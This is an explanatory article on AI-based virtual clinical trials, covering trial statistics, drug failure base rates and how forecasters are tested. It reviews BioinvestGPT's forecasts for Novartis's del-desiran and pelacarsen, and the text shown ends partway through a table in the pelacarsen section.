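# Virtual clinical trials: how AI firms forecast whether a drug will fail, and how often they are right

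## How drug trials succeed or fail, and what a virtual trial calculates

In July 2026 BioinvestGPT, a start-up in Copenhagen, simulated a trial of del-desiran, Novartis's experimental drug for a rare muscular dystrophy, and predicted no significant benefit. In September the real late-stage trial missed its goal, and Novartis shares fell 11%. Reuters reported the forecast on 7 October in Beasley's *AI companies run virtual human drug trials* (2026). Greek media covered the story the same day, including Enikos in *Η Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη «δοκιμάζει» φάρμακα σε εικονικούς ασθενείς* (2026).

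A virtual trial, also called an in silico trial, uses computer-simulated patients to calculate how a drug trial would turn out. AI firms told Beasley that these simulations help drugmakers decide which drugs to develop further and value companies they might buy. Some simulations take a month or less. Human testing took 10 years from start to finish in 2025, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026).

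### What a real trial tests

Human testing usually runs in three phases. In Phase 1, researchers give the drug to a small group, traditionally healthy volunteers, mainly to learn which doses are safe. In Phase 2, they give it to patients with the disease to look for a first sign that it works, and at what dose. In Phase 3, they test whether it works in many more patients, and regulators normally want these results before they approve a drug.

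In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign participants to get the drug or join a control group. Otherwise, healthier patients might end up in one group, and their better health could be mistaken for an effect of the drug. The control group often receives a placebo, a dummy treatment that looks like the real one. People in trials get better or worse for many reasons unrelated to the drug, and the placebo group shows how much change to expect without it. Statisticians call each group an "arm" and estimate the drug's effect as the difference in outcomes between the arms.

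A trial succeeds or fails on its primary endpoint, a single measurement chosen before the trial begins. In a muscle disease trial, this might be the change in a strength score after a year. Choosing it in advance matters because trials measure many things. If researchers ran 20 independent comparisons on a useless drug, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, they would have a 64% chance of finding at least one false effect.

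The usual threshold for statistical significance is 5%. A result is significant if a useless drug would produce a difference at least that large, in either direction, less than 5% of the time. A trial fails if the difference on its primary endpoint doesn't meet this threshold, which can happen even if the drug works. Power is the chance that a trial gives a significant result if the drug has a stated true effect. Companies commonly plan for 80% or 90% power, so they accept a 20% or 10% risk of missing an effect of the size they hope for.

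### How often drugs fail, and why

*Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (Chancellor, 2024), a white paper from the data company Citeline, gives success rates by phase for 10,954 development programmes between 2014 and 2023. A programme is one drug paired with one disease. Of the programmes in Phase 1, 47.3% moved on to Phase 2. Of those in Phase 2, 28.0% moved on to Phase 3, and 55.0% of those in Phase 3 led to an application for approval. Regulators approved 91.8% of applications. Multiplying the four rates gives 6.7%, the chance that a programme entering Phase 1 ends in approval. That chance ranged from 19.1% for blood disorders to 4.5% for respiratory disease, and was 5.3% for neurology. Industry-wide rates have since held steady, according to *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026).

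These numbers give a base rate, the share of comparable trials that succeed, and any forecaster has to do better than it. Someone who predicted failure for every Phase 2 programme in Citeline's data would have been right 72% of the time without knowing anything about the drugs. That figure only approximates the trial failure rate, because Citeline counts programmes that advance, and a company can shelve a drug whose trial met its endpoint if the market looks too small.

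Companies also now abandon drugs earlier. Chancellor found that the Phase 1 success rate fell from over 75% in 2006–2008 to below 40% in 2021–2023, partly because companies now enrol patients in Phase 1 and look for early signs of benefit. In an interview for Pharmaceutical Executive's *Why Dealmaking Is Now a Survival Skill* (2026), he said that 38% of disclosed failures happened in Phase 1, up from 32% in 2020. He called this good management because it stops weak drugs before they get expensive.

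Beasley puts the overall approval rate higher, at around 12% of drug candidates. The industry body PhRMA has published the same number, as *What is the impact of patient recruitment on offshoring of clinical trials?* notes, and Clarivate's *Innovation comes with hefty price tag as biopharma R&D spend climbs* gives the equivalent failure rate of about 88%. Much of the gap between 12% and 6.7% probably comes from whether people count drugs or programmes. If a company tests one drug in four diseases and wins approval in one, that is one success out of one when counted by drug, but one out of four when counted by programme. Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies*, counted by drug for 18 large companies and found 274 US approvals from 2,092 active ingredients, or about 13%. The choice of companies also matters. Wong, Siah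 and Lo (2018), in *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters*, warned that earlier estimates rested on fairly small samples from databases curated by the industry.

Beasley adds that the rate has changed little in decades, which is roughly right. Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues (2026), in *Need for NAMs*, pooled 25 publications and found average failure rates of about 90% in the 1960s and 91% in the 2010s. The rate dipped to about 80% in the 1980s, though the older studies often covered fewer than 100 drugs.

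Reuters also reports that the industry spends $140 billion a year on human testing. According to R&D World, development-stage companies alone spend $73 billion a year on research and development, over a quarter of the industry's total. That puts the total below $290 billion, so human testing would take about half of it. Filipova and colleagues cite estimates that roughly 75% of research and development spending goes to drugs that fail. Companies therefore have a commercial interest in forecasting failure before they spend the money.

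Most failures are biological. Across 36 datasets, Filipova and colleagues attribute about 77% to the drug itself, mostly to weak efficacy or poor safety, and about 23% to commercial, strategic or undisclosed reasons. Several of them work for organisations that campaign against animal testing or develop alternatives to it, and their paper uses the 77% to argue against animal studies. But the figure is close to the 79% that *Open Targets Platform*, a paper on a public database of drug targets, attributes to efficacy and safety. Some failures also come from poor trial design, and Foster's *Can virtual patients predict whether a drug will succeed?* lists the wrong patients, the wrong endpoint and the wrong dose. A simulation could in principle catch all of these, but it can't predict that a company will lose interest in a market.

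AI has so far had its main effect earlier in the process, mostly in designing molecules. Roland reports a 75% success rate in Phase 1 for AI-enabled programmes at small companies, well above the rate for comparable programmes without AI. In Phase 2, which first tests whether a drug works in patients, the two groups succeeded at about the same rate. The sample is small, but there is no sign yet that better molecules have made efficacy easier to predict.

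### A virtual trial, step by step

The details differ from firm to firm. The basic procedure has six steps.

1. **Choose the eligibility criteria.** The modeller takes them from the real trial's protocol: age, diagnosis, severity, other medicines.
2. **Generate patients.** A virtual patient is one set of simulated characteristics and responses that stands for a possible participant, for example a 52-year-old woman with a certain gene variant, a starting strength score and a yearly rate of decline. A virtual population is many such patients, weighted so that together they resemble the people the trial would enrol. If 30% of real participants will be over 65 but only 15% of the virtual ones are, each older virtual patient gets a weight of 2 and each younger one about 0.82.
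3. **Model the drug's effect.** This can be a long chain of equations running from the dose to the blood concentration, the tissue and finally the endpoint. It can also be a single number added to each treated patient's score.
4. **Simulate both arms.** The program assigns virtual patients to drug or placebo at random and calculates an outcome for each, including measurement error and people who drop out.
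5. **Apply the planned test.** The program runs the same statistical test on the same primary endpoint as the real trial will, with the same threshold.
6. **Repeat many times.** Each repeat draws new patients and new random errors. The share of repeats with a significant benefit is the forecast probability of success.

Step 3 matters most, as a small example shows. Suppose a trial has 75 patients per arm, the endpoint's standard deviation (the typical spread between patients) is 1, and the drug truly improves the average score by 0.5. The estimated difference between the two groups varies by chance, with a standard error of √(1/75 + 1/75) ≈ 0.163. To show a statistically significant benefit, the trial must observe a difference of at least 1.96 × 0.163 ≈ 0.32. The true effect is (0.5 − 0.32) / 0.163 ≈ 1.10 standard errors above that threshold. Under a normal distribution, the chance of reaching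 the threshold, called the trial's power, is about 86%.

Before the trial, nobody knows whether the true effect is 0.5. Suppose the evidence so far supports a more modest belief, that the effect is normally distributed with mean 0.3 and standard deviation 0.3. Averaging power over that belief gives the assurance, which is a probability that the trial succeeds. The uncertainty about the drug and the chance variation in the trial combine to give a standard deviation of √(0.3² + 0.163²) ≈ 0.342. The mean of 0.3 is about 0.06 of these standard deviations below the 0.32 needed for success, so the chance of success is about 48%.

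| What the modeller assumes about the true effect | Chance of a significant benefit |
|---|---|
| Exactly 0.5 | 86% |
| Exactly 0.3 | 45% |
| Exactly 0.1 | 9% |
| Mean 0.5, standard deviation 0.3 | 70% |
| Mean 0.3, standard deviation 0.3 | 48% |
| Mean 0.1, standard deviation 0.3 | 26% |

The trial is identical in every row. Only the assumption about the drug changes, and the forecast moves from 9% to 86%.

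Repeating the simulation ten thousand times will estimate the 48% to within about one percentage point, but it won't show whether 0.3 was a sensible guess. Enrolling 300 real patients per arm would raise the assurance to about 67%, but no trial of any size could raise it above 84%, because the stated belief leaves a 16% chance that the drug does nothing or does harm. So when a firm announces that its virtual trial failed, it is useful to ask where the firm got the effect it assumed.

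### Four methods that share a name

Journalists and companies use "AI trial prediction" for at least four different things, and they differ mostly in how they answer that question.

Mechanistic simulation calculates a drug's effect from equations for the biology of the disease and the action of the drug. Foster describes the main building blocks. Pharmacokinetic/pharmacodynamic models fit observed data on how a drug's concentration changes over time and how the body responds. Physiologically based models start instead from anatomy and calculate how organs absorb, distribute and clear the drug. Quantitative systems pharmacology adds the interactions between the drug and a whole biological system. In principle, the equations can cover a drug that no one has yet tested in patients, but a wrong or missing equation produces an answer that looks just as precise as a right one. BioinvestGPT seems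 to take this approach, since it told Beasley that it uses DNA sequencing to simulate a body that fits the eligibility criteria and then applies a model of the drug.

Other firms estimate a drug's effect from patient records. Their software finds patterns in how past patients with given characteristics responded to given treatments, then predicts responses for new combinations. QuantHealth, a company in Tel Aviv, works this way. So does EmulatRx, a system of cooperating AI agents from Weill Cornell Medicine that simulates and refines trial designs with data from real patients, according to GMJ News' *Multi-agent AI system accelerates clinical trial design using real-world patient data* (2026). Records contain little or nothing about a new drug, so the model has to predict its effect from similar drugs. Biogen's Diana Gallagher told Beasley about a version of this problem in lupus. Regulators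 have approved only two biologic drugs for the disease, she said, so an algorithm trained on that history may be prone to predict failure whatever the drug.

A third approach estimates a trial's chance of success from how similar trials ended. The program reads a description of the trial, including the drug, its target, the disease, the sponsor and the design. Nanjing University's *TrialBench, the First Multimodal AI Platform for Clinical-Trial Prediction, Released* (2025) describes 23 shared datasets that researchers can now use for such forecasts, covering eight prediction tasks. The forecast is in effect a refined base rate. It can be accurate, but it is not a virtual trial because it doesn't simulate how patients respond to the drug.

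By contrast, a digital twin here means a prediction of how one real trial participant would have fared on the control treatment. No patient can take both the drug and the placebo, as Yicai's *“AI医生”卖不出去，“AI患者”却已经被标到了260多万* (2026) points out, so the twin estimates the outcome that can't be observed. The American company Unlearn trains its model on past trials and predicts each participant's placebo outcome from measurements taken at the start. The real trial still measures the drug's effect, but with fewer control patients. Accurate twins are therefore not evidence that anyone can forecast whether a drug will work.

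### Testing a forecaster

There are two ways to check any of these methods. A retrospective test runs the model on trials whose results already existed when someone built or ran it. A prospective forecast is fixed and dated before the result is known. A developer can run hundreds of retrospective tests cheaply in an afternoon, but they tend to overstate the model's accuracy because of data leakage, which means that information about the results influences the prediction.

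Leakage is sometimes obvious, as when the same trial appears in both the training data and the test data, but more often it is subtle. Sponsors update registry entries after a trial ends, so a field such as the final number of participants may reveal that the trial stopped early. A language model's training data may include the press release. A modeller who knows that the drug failed may, in good faith, adjust an uncertain parameter until the simulation fails too. Owl Posting's *Drugs currently in clinical trials will likely not be impacted by AI* tries to check whether an AI literature tool could have detected one of the biggest Phase 3 failures ever. The experiment is reasonable, but it is informative only if the tool has no access to anything written after the failure, including later papers that mention it in passing.

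Even partial leakage can make a model look much more accurate than it is. If a model has memorised the outcomes of 40 out of 100 past trials and is right on 60% of the other 60, it scores 40 + 36 = 76 out of 100. On trials that have not yet reported, it will be right about 60% of the time.

A date fixes that problem, but a firm can still make many forecasts and publicise only those that come true. It helps if an outsider holds the full list in advance, and BioinvestGPT did give Reuters a set of its analyses in July, before the results. The forecast must also be specific enough to be wrong. Phase Advance, another simulation company, told Foster that it had prospectively predicted 10 trials with more than 29,000 participants, and that the "selected clinical endpoints" came within 99.94 percent of the observed outcomes. If that means a typical error of 0.06%, the claim is hard to believe. Suppose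 such a trial has 1,450 patients per arm and 10% of them suffer a heart attack. If the same trial were run again, chance alone would typically shift that 10% by more than half a percentage point, about a hundred times the claimed error. Even a close match on each arm wouldn't show that a model can predict the drug's effect. If patients average 50 points on placebo and 51 on the drug, a model that predicts 50 for both is within 2% each time but misses the entire effect.

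## Del-desiran: the predicted failure that made the news

BioinvestGPT forecast del-desiran's failure before the trial result was public. Reuters had the forecast in July, and Novartis announced the result on 8 September. A correct forecast is also stronger evidence that the firm's model works if the forecast was specific and the failure was hard to predict from the drug's earlier results.

### The disease and the drug

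Del-desiran, short for delpacibart etedesiran, is a treatment for myotonic dystrophy type 1, a rare inherited disease that weakens muscles, can affect the heart and breathing, and shortens life. Its hallmark is myotonia, in which muscles can't relax quickly after they contract, so a person may struggle to let go of a door handle. Existing drugs can relieve myotonia well, according to the review *Treatment updates in myotonic disorders*, but none changes the course of the muscle weakness or the damage to other organs.

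The cause is a stretch of repeated DNA in the DMPK gene. Everyone has some repeats of the letters CTG there, but people with the disease have far more, sometimes thousands. When a cell copies the gene into messenger RNA, the extra repeats make the RNA fold into hairpins that trap a family of proteins called MBNL, as NeurologyLive's *AOC Del-desiran Demonstrates Target Engagement in Phase 1/2 MARINA Trial* (2026) explains. Cells need these proteins for splicing, which means cutting pieces out of an RNA copy and joining the rest. With too little free MBNL, cells splice the RNA of many other genes incorrectly. One of those genes makes a channel that helps muscle fibres relax after a contraction, which is why patients have trouble releasing their grip.

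Del-desiran targets the toxic RNA directly. Its active part is a small interfering RNA (siRNA), a short piece of RNA that matches the DMPK message and directs the cell's machinery to destroy it. An siRNA doesn't easily enter muscle by itself, so Avidity Biosciences, the San Diego company that developed the drug, attached it to an antibody. The antibody binds to transferrin receptor 1, a protein on the surface of muscle cells, and the cells take in the antibody and siRNA together.

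For a patient to benefit, enough siRNA must reach the muscle, toxic RNA levels must fall, MBNL proteins must come free, splicing must improve, and the muscle must work better, in that order. A mechanistic model of the drug would need an equation for each step.

### What the early trial found

Avidity tested most of the chain in MARINA, a randomised, double-blind Phase 1/2 trial with 38 participants. *An Antibody-Oligonucleotide Conjugate for Myotonic Dystrophy Type 1* (Johnson, Tai and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results in the New England Journal of Medicine. The primary endpoint was safety, but the researchers also took muscle biopsies to measure how much siRNA had reached the muscle and what it had done there.

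| Group | People | siRNA in muscle (nmol/L) | Change in DMPK RNA | Improvement in splicing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 10 | – | 0.9% | 7% |
| 1 mg/kg, one dose | 6 | 0.16 | −46% | 3% |
| 2 mg/kg, three doses | 9 | 0.45 | −44% | 17% |
| 4 mg/kg, three doses | 13 | 1.43 | −37% | 16% |

The drug clearly reached muscle and lowered its target, but the other results in the table are harder to interpret. Between the lowest and highest doses, the amount of siRNA in muscle rose about ninefold, but DMPK RNA fell no further. The group with the largest fall in DMPK RNA had the smallest improvement in splicing, smaller even than the placebo group's. Timing may explain some of this, since the researchers measured splicing after 43 days in the 1 mg group and after 92 days in the other two. Splicing improved by 7% in the placebo group, so the higher doses improved it by only about 10 percentage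 points more than placebo.

The higher-dose patients did better than the placebo group on several measures of function, including hand-opening speed and grip strength. On quantitative muscle testing, a combined strength score, the 4 mg group gained 3.84 points in six months while the placebo group lost 1.01, NeurologyLive reports. Results on walking tests were mixed. All these measures were exploratory, meaning that the researchers had not designed the trial to settle them, and the groups were tiny. The 2 mg and 4 mg cohorts also started with more severe disease because Avidity had widened the entry criteria, according to Becker (2026) in *Science News*, a summary for a society of neuromuscular specialists.

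One patient on the highest dose suffered memory loss and impaired vision within a day of an infusion, and scans showed damage on both sides of the brain. The investigators attributed these effects to the treatment. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) placed a partial hold on the drug in September 2022 and lifted it in October 2024.

Participants could continue in an extension study. *Long‐term safety and tolerability of del‐desiran in myotonic dystrophy type 1*, by Johnson, Hamel and colleagues, describes it as open-label, meaning everyone knew the participants were getting the drug. The study had no placebo group, so it provides little evidence about whether the drug works.

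There were public grounds for doubt well before the Phase 3 result. When Avidity first announced the MARINA data, Citeline's *Avidity's Phase I/II Success In Myotonic Dystrophy Obscured By Caveats* reported that some analysts had criticised the muddled results by dose. In February 2026 NeurologyLive listed the trial's small size, short duration and uneven groups as limitations, and noted that nobody yet knew how much lasting clinical benefit better splicing would bring. The critics questioned the evidence but did not forecast failure. The trial's lead investigator, Nicholas Johnson, called the data "very encouraging".

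### A $12 billion purchase

Novartis was more confident than the sceptics, and in 2025 it agreed to buy Avidity for about $12 billion. It completed the deal on 27 February 2026. Novartis gained three drugs that use an antibody to carry RNA into muscle, of which del-desiran was the most advanced, according to European Biotechnology's *Novartis' $12B Avidity bet suffers Phase 3 blow*. On the day it announced the deal, Novartis raised its forecast of annual sales growth for 2024–2029 from 5% to 6%.

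GEN's *Novartis Shares Slide After Neuromuscular Candidate Acquired with Avidity Fails Phase III* reports that Novartis's chief executive, Vas Narasimhan, told CNBC in July 2026 that he expected peak sales of "$5 billion-plus" a year. BioinvestGPT ran its simulation in the same month.

### HARBOR and its result

The Phase 3 trial, HARBOR, compared del-desiran with placebo in about 150 people, according to Novartis (2026). Horak, in *Phase 3 trial of experimental DM1 treatment fails to hit main goal*, reports nearly 160 participants, aged 16 to 65. Participants received seven infusions, one every eight weeks, and the trial lasted 54 weeks. Neither they nor their doctors knew who was getting the drug.

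The primary endpoint was video hand opening time (vHOT). A participant grips and then opens the hand on camera, and trained reviewers time the opening. The key secondary endpoints were grip strength, the muscle testing score, a questionnaire on daily activities and the time to walk or run 10 metres.

On 8 September Novartis announced that del-desiran did not significantly improve hand opening time compared with placebo. It also reported "evidence of clinical activity" in secondary endpoints and exploratory analyses, and no new safety problems. *Del-Desiran Fails to Meet Primary Endpoint in Phase 3 HARBOR Trial* (NeurologyLive, 2026) points out that Novartis gave no numbers for any endpoint.

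Without numbers, "clinical activity" could mean very little. If the drug did nothing and the four secondary endpoints were independent, there would still be a 94% chance that at least one favoured the drug, and about a 10% chance that at least one showed a statistically significant benefit. Real measures of muscle function tend to move together, which lowers both figures, but exploratory analyses give a company many more chances to find a favourable result. Novartis may have seen much more convincing evidence than this, but it hasn't shown it.

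Novartis shares fell 11% on the Swiss exchange after the news, from 125.46 to 111.80 francs, their worst day since March 2020. The fall erased about $30 billion of market value, two and a half times what Novartis had paid for Avidity. GEN reports a larger fall of 14% for the company's New York shares, but that figure probably also reflects the failure of Novartis's heart drug pelacarsen, which the company announced after the market closed on Friday 4 September. Swiss investors could react to that announcement on Monday, but US exchanges were closed for Labor Day.

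Even the fall in Novartis's Swiss shares isn't an exact measure of what investors thought del-desiran was worth. Analysts in pharmaphorum's *Novartis falls sharply on another major R&D setback* (2026) said the result could also hurt confidence in the other two Avidity drugs. An analyst quoted in Bell's *Novartis RNA drug falls short in rare muscle disease study* (2026) thought it could raise questions about Novartis's judgement in buying companies. But the shares wouldn't have dropped that far if investors had expected the trial to fail.

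No fuller HARBOR results appear to have come out since. On 27 October Novartis reduced the value of del-desiran in its accounts by $1.9 billion, according to watson's *Novartis ist im dritten Quartal zurück auf Wachstumskurs* (2026). This was most of the $2.2 billion that trial setbacks cost the company that quarter, according to The Irish Times' *Novartis reports $2.2bn hit from drug trial setbacks, but lifts guidance* (2026). The write-down was partial, so Novartis apparently still expects to earn something from the drug.

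### What BioinvestGPT predicted

Bragi Lovetrue and his wife, Idonae Lovetrue, founded BioinvestGPT in 2024. Of the firm's six forecasts that have results so far, Beasley counts five as correct.

Almost everything public about the method comes from two sentences in Beasley's article, which describe a body simulated from DNA sequencing and a model of the drug. Lovetrue also said the firm can "pinpoint the reason why a drug is effective and safe", and often why it isn't. Web searches for the firm and its founders turn up no technical paper, though a patent application or other document may exist.

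| What an outsider would need to judge the forecast | What Reuters reported |
|---|---|
| Date | July 2026, before the result |
| Predicted outcome | An "insignificant clinical benefit" |
| Type of model | A simulated body plus a model of the drug |
| Data | "DNA sequencing", with no source or number of genomes |
| Equations and parameters | Nothing |
| Endpoint simulated | Nothing |
| Predicted size of the effect | Nothing |
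| Probability of failure | Nothing |
| Reason for the predicted failure | Nothing specific to del-desiran |

Beasley calls the July analyses "detailed", so the document Reuters holds may fill some of these gaps. Readers of the article can't tell.

The predicted outcome, an "insignificant clinical benefit", is ambiguous. It could mean a benefit too small to matter to patients, or one that would not reach statistical significance. Enikos told Greek readers that the model had predicted a clinical benefit "without statistical significance". It cites only Reuters, so the wording is probably a translator's decision and not extra information from the firm.

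The statistical and clinical readings are different predictions. In a trial with 5,000 patients per arm, a difference of 0.04 standard deviations is statistically significant, though few patients would notice it. In a trial the size of HARBOR, with 75 per arm, the difference has to reach about 0.32 standard deviations to be significant. A drug with a true effect of 0.3, which might well matter to someone who struggles to let go of a cup, would fall short of significance more often than not. BioinvestGPT's prediction was correct under the statistical reading, but nobody outside Novartis can yet say whether it was correct under the clinical one, because the size of the benefit is unpublished.

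Enikos's summary is also wrong to suggest that AI limited the enormous financial cost by predicting the failure. The forecast saved Novartis no money, because by July the company had owned Avidity for months and the trial was about to report. A forecast could have saved Novartis money on del-desiran only if someone had made it before the purchase and the company had believed it.

### From DNA to hand opening time

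The reported method doesn't explain how BioinvestGPT predicted del-desiran's effect. DNA sequences can help a modeller build virtual patients. In myotonic dystrophy, people with more CTG repeats tend to fall ill earlier and more severely, so a virtual population could include a realistic range of repeat lengths. But DNA sequences alone can't show how much faster a patient will open a hand after a year on del-desiran. That estimate has to come from a model of the drug, and the obvious patient data for building one came from MARINA and its extension. Beasley doesn't report whether BioinvestGPT used those data.

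The forecast can depend heavily on how a modeller converts splicing into hand opening, as an invented example shows. Suppose patients take 10 seconds on average to open their hands, and the change over a year varies between patients with a standard deviation of 4 seconds. MARINA's higher doses improved splicing by about 10 percentage points more than placebo. One modeller might assume that hand opening improves by the same proportion, which is 1 second, or 0.25 standard deviations. With 75 patients per arm, the trial would then have a 33% chance of success. Another might assume that muscles respond more strongly, so that the same change in splicing saves 2 seconds, or 0.5 standard deviations, which would raise the chance of success to 86%.

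Both modellers could use the same genomes, virtual patients and biopsies. They disagree only about the strength of the link between splicing and hand opening, which MARINA was too small to estimate precisely. A reader who doubted that link could also have predicted HARBOR's failure without a simulation.

### Why HARBOR may have missed

A drug trial can miss its primary endpoint for several reasons, and they have very different implications for a model that predicted the miss.

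Del-desiran may lower DMPK RNA without helping patients. In biopsies, the RNA fell by 37–46% in the treated groups and hardly changed on placebo, so the drug is unlikely to be completely inert. But the remaining toxic RNA may still trap too much MBNL, or years of disease may have damaged muscles in ways that better splicing can't repair within 54 weeks.

A small real benefit would also explain the result. It would fit the modest improvement in splicing, Novartis's claim of clinical activity and its decision to write off only part of the drug's value. The last two are weak evidence, since Novartis has an interest in seeing promise in a drug it paid so much for.

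The endpoint may also have been too noisy. Novartis describes vHOT as a "novel measure", and BioPharm International's *Drug Digest* notes that nobody has addressed how the choice of endpoint may have affected the result. Myotonia usually eases as a person repeats a movement, so the number of practice attempts could change a score. Noise reduces a trial's power, which is its chance of detecting a real effect. If a drug's effect is 0.5 standard deviations on a clean measure, and a poorer measure increases the spread between patients by half, the power of a trial with 75 patients per arm drops from 86% to 53%.

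Avidity's competitor Dyne Therapeutics is testing its own drug against the same toxic RNA, in a Phase 3 trial of about 150 people over 48 weeks. Dyne chose a different primary endpoint before HARBOR failed: the time a patient takes to stand up from a chair and sit down five times, according to RTTNews' *Dyne Highlights Positive Cardiopulmonary Data in DMD*. If Dyne's drug succeeds, people will suspect Avidity's endpoint more, but that wouldn't prove the endpoint was at fault, because the two drugs also differ in how they reach muscle and destroy the RNA.

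Finally, patients on placebo may have improved, because people get better at a test with practice and some try harder in a trial. Improvement on placebo doesn't by itself hide a drug's effect, though it is often given as a reason for failed trials. If both groups gain a second from practice and the drug adds another second, the difference between them is still one second. The effect is hidden when practice leaves little room for the drug to improve the result further, for example because patients with mild myotonia already open their hands about as fast as anyone can. Even a biopsy measure can drift without treatment; in MARINA, splicing improved by 7% in the placebo group. Novartis hasn't said how HARBOR's placebo patients did.

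A small benefit seems the most likely explanation, possibly made worse by a noisy endpoint, but the evidence is weak. The estimated effect and its margin of error would make this much easier to judge. In a trial of this size, the 95% confidence interval extends about 0.32 standard deviations either side of the estimate. An estimate of 0.02 would give an interval from −0.30 to 0.34, which would suggest that the drug barely helps, if at all. An estimate of 0.28 would give an interval from −0.04 to 0.60, so a large benefit would still be possible. Novartis's statement of 8 September is consistent with either result.

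The published forecast doesn't distinguish between these explanations either. If it is read as a prediction of statistical failure, it is correct under all four. A model could be badly wrong about the biology, for instance by predicting that siRNA never reaches muscle, and still be counted as correct when the trial failed because of a noisy endpoint.

### How much one correct forecast is worth

A correct forecast should still raise confidence in BioinvestGPT's model somewhat, but less so if a forecaster with no special skill could easily have been right.

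Citeline's figures show 55% of Phase 3 programmes moving on to an application for approval, so someone who predicted failure for a randomly chosen programme would be right roughly 45% of the time. Suppose a skilled model's predictions of failure come true 80% of the time, and that before September an observer thought there was a 20% chance that BioinvestGPT had such a model. After the HARBOR result, the observer's estimate would rise to 0.2 × 0.8 / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.45), or about 31%.

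The failure surprised the market, so it is fair to give the firm more credit than this. If investors had good reason to put HARBOR's chance of success at 70%, an unskilled prediction of failure had only a 30% chance of being right, and the observer's 20% should rise to 40%. But MARINA's weaknesses were public, so a careful reader might have put the chance of failure well above 30%. Reuters also led its story with del-desiran because the forecast came true and the losses were huge, and it might have chosen a different drug if HARBOR had succeeded.

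If BioinvestGPT's July analysis predicts the difference in hand opening time, or which secondary endpoints would improve, outsiders can compare those predictions with HARBOR's full results once Novartis publishes them. A close match on several endpoints would be much less likely to happen by luck than a single correct prediction of failure.

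## Pelacarsen: the forecast that was wrong

BioinvestGPT also predicted that pelacarsen, a Novartis drug meant to prevent heart attacks and strokes, would succeed. On 4 September 2026, four days before the del-desiran announcement, Novartis said the drug had failed. The New England Journal of Medicine published the full results on 7 November, so outsiders can compare them with the forecast, which they still can't do for del-desiran. The forecasting firm has also given a reason for its mistake.

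### Lipoprotein(a) and how pelacarsen lowers it

Lipoprotein(a), or Lp(a), is a particle that carries cholesterol in the blood. It resembles LDL, the "bad" cholesterol particle, but has an extra protein attached, apolipoprotein(a) or apo(a). Levels vary widely between people but stay fairly stable within one person, because a single gene, LPA, largely sets them. NPR's *A promising new medicine against heart disease fails unexpectedly* (2026) reports that about a fifth of the world's population has a high level. Researchers think too much Lp(a) promotes clotting and inflammation in the arteries. CNN's *A promising drug for an inherited heart risk flops, stunning doctors* (2026) reports that people with the highest levels are two to four times as likely to have a heart attack as people with the lowest.

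Liver cells make apo(a) separately, and it joins an LDL-like particle only at the cell surface or outside the cell, according to the review *Lipoprotein(a) in cardiovascular disease*. Pelacarsen, an antisense oligonucleotide, acts before that step. This short synthetic strand binds to the messenger RNA for apo(a), so the liver makes less of the protein and fewer Lp(a) particles form.

### The genetic evidence

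A high level of Lp(a) could accompany heart disease without causing it. To find out, researchers used Mendelian randomisation, which relies on people inheriting gene variants by chance, much as a trial assigns participants to groups at random. People who inherit high Lp(a) should otherwise resemble people who don't, so if they have more heart attacks, Lp(a) is probably a cause. Kronenberg (2016) reports in *Human Genetics and the Causal Role of Lipoprotein(a) for Various Diseases* that researchers first used the method in the 1990s, to study Lp(a).

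Genetic studies consistently linked higher Lp(a) to a higher risk of heart disease. The review *Lipoprotein(a) as a Causal Risk Factor for Cardiovascular Disease* describes an analysis of 40,486 people in three Danish cohorts, in which each inherited doubling of Lp(a) was associated with a 22% higher risk of heart attack. In a comparison of 3,145 coronary patients with 3,352 healthy people, two variants that raise Lp(a) were associated with 70% and 92% higher odds of coronary disease. *Frequent LPA KIV-2 Variants Lower Lipoprotein(a) Concentrations* (Schachtl-Riess, Kheirkhah and colleagues, 2021) found that common variants that lower Lp(a) protect against the disease.

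But a gene variant can affect the body differently from a drug. It acts from birth, while most patients would start pelacarsen in middle age or later, and the variant can change more than one thing in the body at once.

### The HORIZON trial

HORIZON was the first trial to test whether a drug that lowers Lp(a) prevents heart attacks and strokes. Between December 2019 and July 2022, researchers randomly assigned 8,350 people in 42 countries to a monthly injection of pelacarsen or placebo. All had a history of heart attack, stroke or symptomatic artery disease in the legs, and an Lp(a) level of at least 70 mg/dL. The primary endpoint combined cardiovascular death, non-fatal heart attack, non-fatal stroke and urgent surgery or stenting to restore blood flow to the heart.

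*Lp(a) HORIZON Shows Pelacarsen Lowers Lp(a) 78% But Not Cardiovascular Events* (Campbell, 2026) reports that after a year, the median Lp(a) level was 64.4 nmol/L on pelacarsen and 233.4 on placebo. Over a median of 4.7 years, 511 of 4,157 patients on pelacarsen had a cardiovascular event (12.3%), against 503 of 4,165 on placebo (12.1%). The hazard ratio, which compares the rate of events in the two groups, was 1.02 (95% confidence interval 0.90 to 1.15). A ratio of 1 means no difference, so the data are compatible with anything from a 10% cut in the event rate to a 15% increase.

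Steven Nissen, the cardiologist who led the study, told CNN, "It wasn't a near miss," and said that people had "uniformly expected" a favourable result. Novartis has abandoned the drug.

### What a simulation would have predicted

Pelacarsen can prevent heart attacks in a trial only if it lowers Lp(a), the lower level slows the disease in the arteries, and the slower disease leads to fewer events before the trial ends. A blood test can confirm the first step within months. Before September 2026, modellers had to rely mainly on genetics to predict the other two.

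*Impact of Apolipoprotein(a) Isoform Size on Lipoprotein(a) Lowering* (Parish, Hopewell and colleagues, 2018) shows how to turn genetic data into a forecast. It estimates that each risk variant raises Lp(a) by about 110 to 115 nmol/L and multiplies the odds of coronary disease by about 1.5. This implies that having Lp(a) 100 nmol/L lower from birth reduces the odds by about 30%.

A few years of treatment should lower coronary risk less than a lifetime of low Lp(a) does. Taking statins, the standard cholesterol-lowering drugs, for a few years reverses only a third to a half of the coronary risk that genetic studies attribute to lifelong high LDL cholesterol. Parish and colleagues assumed the same proportion for Lp(a) and predicted that each 100 nmol/L reduction would cut coronary risk by 15–20% during a trial.

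The table below uses a simplified version of their calculation. It assumes that treatment delivers half the lifelong benefit in a five-year trial, and proportionally less in a shorter one. If R is the reduction in nmol/L and s is the share of the lifelong benefit delivered during the trial, the predicted cut in risk is 1 − 1.5^(−s × R/112.5).

| Reduction in Lp(a) | 2.5-year trial | 5-year trial | Lower from birth |
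|---|---|---|---|
| 34 nmol/L (niacin, an older drug, in patients with the highest levels) | 3% | 6% | 12% |
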